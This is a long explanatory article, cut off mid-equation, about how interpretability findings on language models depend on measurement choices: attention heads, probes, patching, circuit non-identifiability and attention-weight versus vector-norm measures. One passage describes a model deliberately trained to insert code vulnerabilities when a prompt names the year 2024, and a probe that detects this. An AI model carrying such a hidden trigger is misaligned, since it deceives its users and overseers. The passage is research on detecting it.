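# Re-examining accepted interpretability findings through the way they were measured

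## How researchers measure what goes on inside a language model

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the people who build a language model specify how it learns but not what it learns. The finished model is a very large set of numbers, and researchers have to find out by experiment what those numbers do. They have reported, for example, that certain parts of language models track grammar, that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that small groups of components carry out particular tasks.

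Every report about what goes on inside a language model depends on measurement choices. These are the decisions researchers make to get from a model to a published result, including which quantity to record, which texts to use, what to compare the results against, and what cut-off to set. Researchers could reasonably make most of these decisions in more than one way, and their choice can affect the finding.

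### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the work of layer ℓ as

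$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream is the running vector *h* at each position. Layers only add to it, so its value at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the output of every component so far. This lets researchers separate out what one component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible token.

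The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons. Since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, a neuron is a natural unit to study. The design gives individual entries of the residual stream no such special role, so a concept may lie along any direction.

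An attention module consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. The base version of BERT, the Google model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so "head 5.3" means head 3 of layer 5. A head in BERT can draw on the whole text, while a head in a model that generates text from left to right, such as those in the GPT series, can draw only on the current position and earlier ones.

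### What one attention head computes

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* sets how much of *j*'s value goes into the update at *i*:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_O v_j$$

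Here *d* is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The left-hand formula is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights, and when α is large, researchers say that position *i* "attends to" position *j*. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with *d*, which would make training difficult. The matrix W_O maps each value vector back into the space of the residual stream, and the head adds the total, *o*, to the stream at position *i*.

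In the three-token text "Anna says she", an attention head with *d* = 4 might have the query (2, 0, 1, 0) at "she" and the keys (1, 3, 2, 0) for "Anna", (0, 1, 0, 2) for "says" and (1, 0, 0, 1) for "she". Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding gives 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67 for "Anna", 0.09 for "says" and 0.24 for "she".

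Suppose that the first two entries of the transformed value vectors W_O v are (3, 0) for "Anna", (0, 10) for "says" and (1, −1) for "she". The head adds the weighted sum, 0.67 × (3, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (1, −1), or about (2.24, 0.66), to the residual stream at "she". The word "says" has the smallest attention weight but the largest effect on the second entry, so a token's attention weight is not the same as its contribution.

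### Observing, decoding and intervening

Researchers measure what goes on inside a model in three broad ways, which differ in the strongest claim they can support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung is association (A goes together with B), the middle rung is intervention (changing A changes B), and the top rung is counterfactuals (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

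Observation means recording what happens in an ordinary run. An observer may record an attention map, which is a grid of the weights from every position to every other, or activations, the general name for the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. In the example above, an observer would record 0.67. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, extracted the attention maps of all 144 BERT heads over 1,000 random Wikipedia segments and found four heads that put, on average, more than half of their weight on the previous token. Such a result is evidence of an association in the texts examined, but it doesn't show whether anything later in the network depends on the pattern.

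Decoding means training a second, smaller system to read the activations. This is usually a probe, a classifier that takes a vector from inside the model and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the property is decodable at that place in the model. Barez and colleagues describe a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A linear probe distinguished the triggered inputs from the rest with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. This is very good evidence that the probe can serve as an alarm, which may be all a user needs, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. Joshi and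 colleagues cite work from 2021 in which how easily a property could be decoded did not correlate with its importance to the model's task.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the error in rebuilding the original vector and the total activity of the dictionary items. Researchers then name an item after looking at the texts on which it is active. Many different dictionaries can do about equally well on both penalties, so a low error shows that a compact description of the activations exists, but not that it is the only one or that the language model computes with the dictionary's items.

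Researchers intervene on a model by changing something inside it and observing how the output changes. Ablation, one such intervention, replaces a component's output with something uninformative. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two versions, which substitute either zero or the component's average output. In the worked example, zero ablation would replace (2.24, 0.66) with (0, 0) and let the rest of the network run as before.

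Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) used it to study how models choose between "them" and "her" in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*. They ran a model on prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and recorded the probability of "them". They then ran it on a matched prompt with "bike" in place of "sister", which makes "them" a poor continuation, and stored the activations. Next, they repeated the original run, replaced one head's activation with the stored one, and computed the percentage change in the probability of "them". A large drop marks the head as relevant. Two heads in layer 23 of the model Qwen3-1.7B had the strongest effect.

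An intervention can support only the narrow causal claim that replacing a particular component in a particular way changes a particular score on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues note that authors often go on to call the component "the" mechanism. A successful patch does not justify this, because it does not rule out other routes through the network that could produce the same behaviour. Nor does an ablation with no effect show that the component normally plays no part, because another component may have made up for the loss.

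*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax and found that only 19% used interventional methods. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allows. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. How strong a claim seems often depends on how readers understand ordinary verbs like "encodes" and "mediates".

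### The choices behind one claim

"Links" is another such verb, as in the invented claim that head 5.3 links pronouns to their nouns. A claim like this could easily come from the following procedure. Researchers run a 12-layer English model on 1,000 news passages. For each pronoun, they record which other word it gives the most attention weight in each of the 144 heads. In head 5.3, that word is the right noun 60% of the time. Guessing the nearest noun would be right 30% of the time, and no other head does better.

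The measure here is how often a head's most-attended word is the correct one. Clark and colleagues used the same measure to test BERT on coreference, the task of identifying which expressions refer to the same thing. Dang and colleagues instead found their heads by patching, then looked at the average attention weights. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) measured the same heads in three ways. They averaged the weight on the link of interest, correlated that weight with whether the model picked the right pronoun, and recorded how accuracy changed when they forced the weight down to 0.01 or up to 0.99.

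Different measurements gave different answers in a small English-to-German model. Six heads stood out for the weight they put on the link between the translated pronoun and the original one, but only two of the six affected accuracy when researchers altered them. Another head put little weight on the noun that the pronoun referred to, yet forcing it to put weight there raised accuracy by up to 2 percentage points. The weight a head puts on a link and the effect of altering that head are separate estimands. An estimand is what a measurement actually estimates, as distinct from what the claim is about. Researchers can also measure weight from the pronoun to the noun or from the noun to the pronoun, and Clark and colleagues tried both directions when they matched heads to grammatical relations.

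Counting the most-attended word as a hit sets no minimum weight, and the result can depend on which tokens are compared. BERT's input includes special marker tokens at the start and at the end of each segment. Clark and colleagues excluded these, noting that for most heads this made little difference to accuracy. Suppose a pronoun gives 0.90 of its weight to a marker, 0.06 to the right noun and 0.04 to everything else. This is a hit if markers are excluded, but a miss if they are included or if the noun must receive at least half of the total weight. Researchers also have to decide whether 60% accuracy is enough to say that a head "links" the words. Finally, head 5.3 came first in a search over 144 heads, so the researchers could have reported its score on the passages they searched or on new ones.

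Some nouns consist of several tokens, so researchers must combine the attention weights on those tokens before they can compute a hit rate. Suppose a surname splits into three tokens with weights 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, while another noun is a single token with weight 0.35. Clark and colleagues add up the weights, so the surname would win with 0.60. Mąka and colleagues take the largest weight, so the surname would lose with 0.30. It would also lose under the mean, which is 0.20. Researchers then average over examples. They can count every pronoun equally or every passage equally, and can pool "it" with "she" or keep them separate.

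The invented study used news passages. Clark and colleagues used CoNLL-2012, a standard collection of texts with hand-marked coreference. They cut each document to 128 tokens to save memory, which also removed any coreference link longer than that. Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) objected in *Mind the GAP* that easy cases, such as a repeated name, greatly outnumber ambiguous pronouns in the corpus behind such tests. They built a set of 8,908 pronoun–name pairs from Wikipedia passages that each contain two names of the same gender, so gender gives no clue. Dang and colleagues used more controlled text, generating 300 sentence openings from templates for each of their two conditions, all of equal length. From the plural condition, they kept only the openings for which the model predicted the plural pronoun.

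The same score can look strong or weak depending on the baseline. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's head 5-4, the real counterpart of head 5.3, picks out a correct antecedent (an earlier mention of the same thing) for 64% of pronouns. Choosing the nearest other mention scored 29%, choosing the nearest mention with the same main word scored 47%, and a simple system of hand-written rules scored 70%. The head therefore scored more than twice as high as the first baseline but lower than the last. *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (2018) compared attention with choosing a random noun, the first noun or the last noun of the preceding sentence. *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020) added a network with random, untrained weights as a baseline.

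The last choice is which model to study. In the syntax literature that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%, so claims about "language models" have often been claims about BERT on English text. Dang and colleagues report that their pronoun heads have counterparts in GPT2-medium. But *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* describes models trained with some or all of their heads pushed towards fixed patterns. These models predicted missing words better than the ordinary version, and none of their heads was good at coreference on its own. Head numbers also do not carry over between models, so anyone who wants to test the claim about head 5.3 in another model has to search for the head again, and must first choose which quantity to search by.

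## Deciding whether a settled finding should be reopened

Almost any interpretability result would change a little under other measurement choices, so the possibility of measuring it another way is a poor reason to reopen it. A finding should be reopened when there is some sign that the original choices led to a wrong or overstated conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the field's statistics, describes four ways this can happen, and most good reasons for reopening a finding fall under one of them.

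### Four ways for a finding to fail

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. It tested thousands of locations separately, and each test had a small chance of a false alarm. The same problem arises when researchers search over attention heads. If they test all 144 heads of BERT for a pattern that none of them has, and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they should expect about seven heads to pass.

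In interpretability, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that an analysis returns for a system with no relevant mechanism in it. The paper gives a small example, a BERT with random weights that had never learned anything. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected analysis found correlations between the model's activations and whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the same thing with some success. Correcting for the number of tests would deal with the correlations. It would not help where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, and the paper separates four kinds of failure:

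- Estimation error is variation that comes from the seed, the sample of texts or the settings. It includes missing corrections like the one in the salmon study.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
- A mismatch between estimand and claim means that the researchers measured something other than what they reported, for instance when they take a successful probe as evidence that the network computes the concept.

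### Explanations as answers to questions

To make these definitions exact, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simple stand-in for the network, which has to give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions. An interpretability task then has three parts. The first, μ, is a collection of questions with a weight on each. A question may be about ordinary runs ("how often does the model output 'her'?") or about interventions ("what would it output if this neuron were set to 1?"). The second, 𝓔, is the set of admissible explanations, such as all linear probes or all circuits, a circuit being a subset of the network's components and connections. The third, *D*, measures the error of an answer. If *q*(ℭ) is the true answer to question *q* for the network ℭ on the inputs of interest, and S_e(*q*) is the answer that explanation *e* gives, the risk of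 the explanation is its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

The best explanation is the member of 𝓔 with the lowest risk. If the lowest risk is still high, the task is misspecified. If two or more explanations tie for the lowest, the task is not identifiable. Estimation error arises because researchers can only try a finite number of questions and texts. A mismatch arises when μ does not contain the questions the claim is about. Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness, two common scores, both fit the formula. For probe accuracy, the question is which label goes with an activation vector, the explanations are linear classifiers, and the risk is measured by counting wrong labels. For circuit faithfulness, the explanations are subsets of the network, and the risk is how far the output probabilities move when researchers ablate everything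 outside the subset.

An example from the paper shows how circuits can tie. A tiny network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals *X*. A circuit can contain neither node, A alone, B alone, or both. Suppose researchers ask only what the network outputs in an ordinary run, and test a circuit by setting the nodes outside it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output every time. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B changes nothing in the network, so researchers can't break the tie with any criterion that treats the two nodes alike.

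More questions can break the tie. Suppose *X* is 1 half of the time, and μ gives a weight of ½ to the ordinary run, ¼ to "what if A is forced to 1?" and ¼ to "what if B is forced to 1?". With A forced to 1, the network always outputs 1. The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it predicts that the output will still equal *X*, which is wrong half of the time. Its risk is therefore ¼ × ½ = 0.125, and {A} has the same risk by the same reasoning. The circuit {A, B} makes no errors, so it alone now has the lowest risk. If researchers could test only the ordinary run, they should report that either node is enough and that the data fit both.

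Ties like this one arise because the network has several pathways that would each be sufficient to produce the behavior. This problem, called overdetermination, mostly affects ablation and circuit discovery. The remedy is to run more tests, usually more targeted interventions, although in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways. Probes and sparse autoencoders suffer more from underspecification, in which there is too little data to choose among many possible explanations. The main remedy there is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting how complex a probe can be.

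### Grounds for reopening

Six grounds follow from this, each with a test that a reader can apply to a published result.

| Ground | Test | Main failure mode | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimand differs from the claim | Could the claim be false while the measured number stayed the same? | Mismatch | Measure the claimed quantity, or narrow the claim |
| Nobody ran a null | Has anyone applied the same analysis to a case without the claimed structure? | Mismatch, sometimes estimation error | Run one and report the difference |
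| The result rests on one model, dataset, threshold or seed | Does the conclusion change under other defensible settings? | Estimation error | Repeat across settings and report the spread |
| Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Does a rival fit all the published evidence but predict a different outcome for some new experiment? | Non-identifiability | Run that experiment, or report the tie |
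| A new tool measures the claimed quantity more directly | Does the new tool need fewer assumptions to get from the number to the claim? | Mismatch or misspecification | Measure again with the new tool |
| Much later work depends on the result | Which later conclusions would fall with it? | Any of the four, at a higher cost | Check the most widely shared assumption first |

The first ground is probably the most common. It includes cases where researchers concluded from a successful patch that they had found "the" mechanism. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against a similar inference about attention heads. Even if a head matters to the behaviour, carries decodable information and has an effect that can be undone, researchers still need matched interventions before assigning it a meaningful role.

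Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked how often papers state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. For activation patching, these would include the assumption that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five of the ten presented a score such as faithfulness as causal support without distinguishing the two. A second audit of thirty papers also found no such section, but its coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about what the full papers contain. The first ten papers were hand-picked and had a single coder. The ten-paper audit shows that the gap exists in prominent papers, but not how common it is.

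A null is a case without the claimed structure, such as a network with random weights. Clark and colleagues instead used an ordinary baseline, comparing BERT's pronoun head with the rule "choose the nearest mention". This showed how good the head was, but not whether their search would also have found an impressive head in a network that cannot resolve pronouns. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines, including random activations, and results shown only on favourable examples among the field's recurring weaknesses.

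In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined how much a finding about one well-known task can depend on the choice of settings. Given a text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Mahale searched for the circuit responsible for this behavior under 15,840 combinations of settings, varying among other things the search method, the type of ablation, the score and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a plain statement about which layers perform the task and how large the circuit is.

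Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and two of them chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the work happens in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it happens in late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Part of the disagreement is about size, but when Mahale held size fixed and compared only the layers, the statements still differed for 27% of pairs. The circuits agreed with each other more than random circuits of the same size did, so they were not arbitrary. The result covers one model and one task. More than half of the combinations were excluded because no circuit met the threshold, which left one of the four scores heavily over-represented.

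Mahale's breakdown also shows which settings to vary. Fixing the score reduced the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, more than fixing any other single setting did. Fixing the random seed, which here selects the prompts, made almost no difference. A study that got the same circuit from five new seeds would look robust without having varied the settings that matter most.

### When two explanations fit

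A second explanation is easy to find for a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 different ways on average. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved as each algorithm required under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

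When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that networks this small differ drastically from language models. They also count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, so many rival explanations would differ little in ways that matter to a user. If a rival explanation nearly always exists, its existence alone can't justify reopening a finding. The rival should also predict a different result in an experiment that researchers could run.

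A dispute over a slightly larger network meets this condition, and it also shows how a missing null and a more direct measurement can affect a finding. The network has one hidden layer. Given two of the 120 permutations of five items, it learns to find the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in succession. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up but concluded that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that send item 1 to position 5, and that the network finds the answer by combining memberships. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their own account equally well, and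 they could not find the rest of that evidence.

Stander and colleagues intervened on their networks to support the coset account. In one intervention, they replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with one that makes them positive. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the training error fell even further, as the coset account predicted and the matrix account did not. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then ran the same interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe. The results went in the same direction. The interventions therefore look like weak support for the coset account, although a different result could still have counted against it.

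Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had identified a real property of individual neurons, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. They proposed a fuller account and measured the explanations in a new way, by turning each into a proof. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network, checks the copy's answers, and calculates how far the real network could deviate from it. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the percentage of inputs the network gets right. A good explanation should give a high minimum in less time than it takes to try all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

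Across 100 trained networks, the coset account gave a guarantee of 0% every time. The new account gave an average guarantee of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. Its guarantees were near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Inspection showed that many of the failures were networks that the new account does not describe, so the method had exposed a misspecification that the earlier tests had missed. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against one, because the person translating the explanation into a proof may do so too pessimistically. Wu and colleagues say this may have happened with the cosets.

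### Results that other work depends on

The sixth ground affects how much doubt researchers need before a check is worth the effort, but unlike the others, it is not evidence of error. Citation counts are a poor guide to how much later work depends on a finding, since many citations are only background. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public system that would trace each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it rests on. Until something like it exists, researchers have to go through the later papers and work out which conclusions would change if the finding were wrong.

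Sometimes the later papers share an unstated assumption. Lin and Liu give the example of work that explains a model's behaviour through individual items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which assumes that the dictionary recovers the model's own units. Leask and colleagues later tested this assumption by comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model, and found that about a third of the items in the larger dictionary were missing from the smaller one.

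Many checks take so little compute that even slight doubt about a finding is enough to justify running them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shuffling a probe's labels or rotating the activations at one layer takes at most one pass through the model, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already saved.

### Reasons that are not enough

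A finding's age is not a reason to reopen it. BERT has not changed since 2019, so a sound measurement of its attention heads is still valid. The assumption that newer models resemble BERT may be out of date, but that is a question about the claim's scope. An unwelcome or surprising conclusion is not a reason to reopen a finding either, unless the surprise leads someone to find a specific flaw.

A failed replication is evidence against a finding only if it measured the same thing as the original study. Mąka and colleagues measured high attention weights in six translation heads. A team that tried to replicate this result by altering the heads would have failed with four of them, although nothing was wrong with the attention measurements. Those failures would still be a good reason to reopen a claim that all six heads help the model choose pronouns.

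Non-identifiability doesn't always matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may only need to predict or control behaviour, so it doesn't have to be the only one that fits. For the probe that detects triggers for insecure code, the finding is the detection rate, and rival accounts of the mechanism don't change it.

### Objections to the statistical view

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements in methods so far have been statistical remedies, such as simpler probes and comparisons with random baselines, which each part of the field introduced separately. This is its answer to the objection, which some researchers would raise, that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. Better methods are possible, as the proofs for permutation networks show, but researchers needed a null and a measure of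 fit to establish that those methods were better.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, rate four families of current methods on three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism turns up across runs and small changes, and predictive if it can be used to predict what the model will do in new conditions.

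| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models, which base their output on concepts that human experts have labelled, do best on falsifiability because an expert can correct a concept and see whether the output improves. But the labels rarely carry over to other tasks. Sparse autoencoders do badly on reproducibility because their dictionaries depend on the training texts. Lee and colleagues cite a dictionary item for refusing requests that was found with chat transcripts but did not work on ordinary web text.

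These ratings are broad judgements and can't settle an individual case. Attention gets three noes, but Mąka and colleagues tested a falsifiable claim when they altered attention weights. A good rating for reproducibility also offers little protection against a missing null, since a probe could find sentiment in random versions of BERT every time the experiment was repeated. The ratings are more useful for deciding which accepted results to re-examine first.

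Realists about mechanisms raise another objection. They hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the job is to find it. The statistical view is compatible with this, because a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, and identifiability is the question of whether the evidence can do that. The permutation dispute gives realism some support, since two rival accounts turned out to be parts of a fuller one, but that account described only about half of the networks.

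Choosing the simplest explanation that fits is a more practical answer to non-identifiability, because scientists often choose between theories this way. The framework allows it as a way of narrowing 𝓔, and it works well against underspecification. However, it does not distinguish between nodes A and B in the example above, and it did not single out one explanation in the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether one extra node is reason enough to dismiss a completely different account. A preference for simplicity is safest when researchers state it as an assumption.

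The framework lets researchers choose the questions and the admissible explanations, so they could choose ones that favour the answer they want. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows this as long as they declare the choice. When some explanation answers every question perfectly, dropping awkward questions would not produce a unique winner, because it can only add to the explanations that tie with it.

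Finally, the paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Researchers looking through attention maps for ideas shouldn't have to provide nulls and error bars. But the exemption doesn't extend to later papers that cite those ideas as established fact. A finding accepted this way has never been properly tested, so the case for testing it is stronger than for most results.

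### The procedure applied to head 5.3

We can try the steps below on the invented claim that head 5.3 links pronouns to their nouns. The evidence for it was a hit rate of 60%, compared with 30% for picking the nearest noun. Suppose the claim is now widely accepted, and one later team has built a translation tool that strengthens this head. The steps are ordered roughly from least to most work.

1. Put the claim next to the measurement. Most readers will take "links" to mean that the model uses the head to work out who "she" is. The measurement is how often one weight is the largest. The claim could be false with the figure still at 60%, so the first ground applies. It would not apply if the original paper had said only that the head attends to the right noun.

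2. List the checks that already exist. There is one model, one type of text and no null. The search over 144 heads is less of a worry than it may seem. If every head were right 30% of the time and each passage had one pronoun, luck alone would lift the best of 144 independent heads to about 34%, which is nowhere near 60%.

3. Score the saved attention maps again under other reasonable rules. Suppose the head is right 60% of the time with marker tokens excluded, 35% with them included, and 10% if the noun must receive at least half of the total weight. Barez and colleagues suggest dividing the range of such results by their mean, which gives 50/35, or 1.43. There is no agreed limit for this number, but a conclusion that depends this heavily on the scoring rule needs a reason for preferring one rule.

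4. Look for a rival. In news text, a pronoun often refers to the subject of the previous clause. A head that simply attends to the latest subject might score 58% on the same passages. The two accounts disagree about sentences like "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped", where "she" is the object of the first clause.

5. Ask what depends on the claim. A survey that mentions head 5.3 as an illustration would need a small correction at most. The translation tool would lose its justification.

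The finding should be reopened. The sentences from step 4 should be tested first, because a few hundred would take an afternoon to write and run. If the head attends to "Anna" as much as it does when Anna is the right answer, the claim fails without any need to intervene on the model. If it attends to "Maria", the attention pattern is what the original researchers thought it was, and the next experiment is to alter the head and test whether the model can still identify who helped.

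## Checking whether attention weights show where information flows

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on the length of its vector as well as its attention weight, as the example "Anna says she" showed. If "she" gives most of its attention weight to "Anna", the head can look as if it is carrying information about Anna to "she" even when the vector is so short that it adds very little. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how often this happens in trained models and which conclusions it undermines. The argument began with BERT and some older text classifiers, and now also covers attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a great deal of attention whatever they mean.

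### What BERT's heads attend to

Clark and colleagues tested whether BERT's attention heads track syntax, using newspaper articles in which linguists had marked how each word depends on another. For each grammatical relation, they scored each head by how often its most-attended word was the correct one, as they did for pronouns. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left, using whichever distance worked best.

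| Relation | Best head | Head's accuracy (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and its noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and its verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

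Some heads match one relation very well, but none does well at syntax in general. The noun-modifier head is no better than always choosing the next word. The heads hold more information together than separately. A classifier that combined the weights of all 144 heads with standard word vectors found the right word 77% of the time, compared with 58% for one that used only word vectors and distances.

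The same study found that much of BERT's attention goes to tokens that have no meaning. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the two separators, the markers that follow each passage. An even split over 128 tokens would give each separator less than 1%. Clark and colleagues considered whether the separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If so, the separators should attend broadly, but over 90% of their attention goes to themselves and each other.

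The original researchers preferred the explanation that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing to do. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, while non-nouns mostly attend to a separator. To test this explanation, the researchers computed how much a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's error at predicting missing words. From layer 5 on, changing the weight on a separator has very little effect on this error. So the original study already contained evidence that these large weights matter little.

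### Measuring the weighted vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a more direct measurement. Write *f(x)* for the transformed value vector that a head computes from the residual stream *x* at a position. The length of each term in the head's weighted sum then measures how much that position adds:

$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)W_O,\qquad \text{contribution of } j=\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$$

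The double bars stand for Euclidean length, and *b* is a learned constant. Suppose a head gives a separator a weight of 0.8 and a noun a weight of 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 2. The separator then contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, while the noun contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is ten times as much despite having a quarter of the weight.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector can turn a miss into a hit when researchers score a head. In the earlier example, the head put 0.90 of a pronoun's weight on a marker and 0.06 on the right noun, which counts as a miss if researchers compare weights alone. With vector lengths of 0.05 for the marker and 2 for the noun, the marker contributes 0.045 and the noun 0.12, so the head scores a hit.

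Kobayashi and colleagues applied both measures to BERT with the texts that Clark and colleagues had used. Separators still received large weights, but their contributions were generally small because short vectors offset those weights in most heads. Across all heads, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the marker at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for everything else. A value of −1 would mean that the largest weights always fall on the shortest vectors. Rare words also tend to have longer vectors than common words, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length, whereas frequency rank and attention weight are almost unrelated.

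The new measurement overturns the claim that BERT takes in a lot of information from separators. It also supports Clark and colleagues' explanation that attending to a separator is a way of doing nothing. It has less bearing on the syntax heads, because their accuracy figures already excluded the special tokens. But lengths also vary among ordinary words, from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head with the most variation, so the word with the largest weight in a syntax head may not always contribute the most.

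The two pieces of evidence about separators are less independent than they look. Treating each weight as a separate input, the effect of a small change in it on the error *L* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot f(x_j)$$

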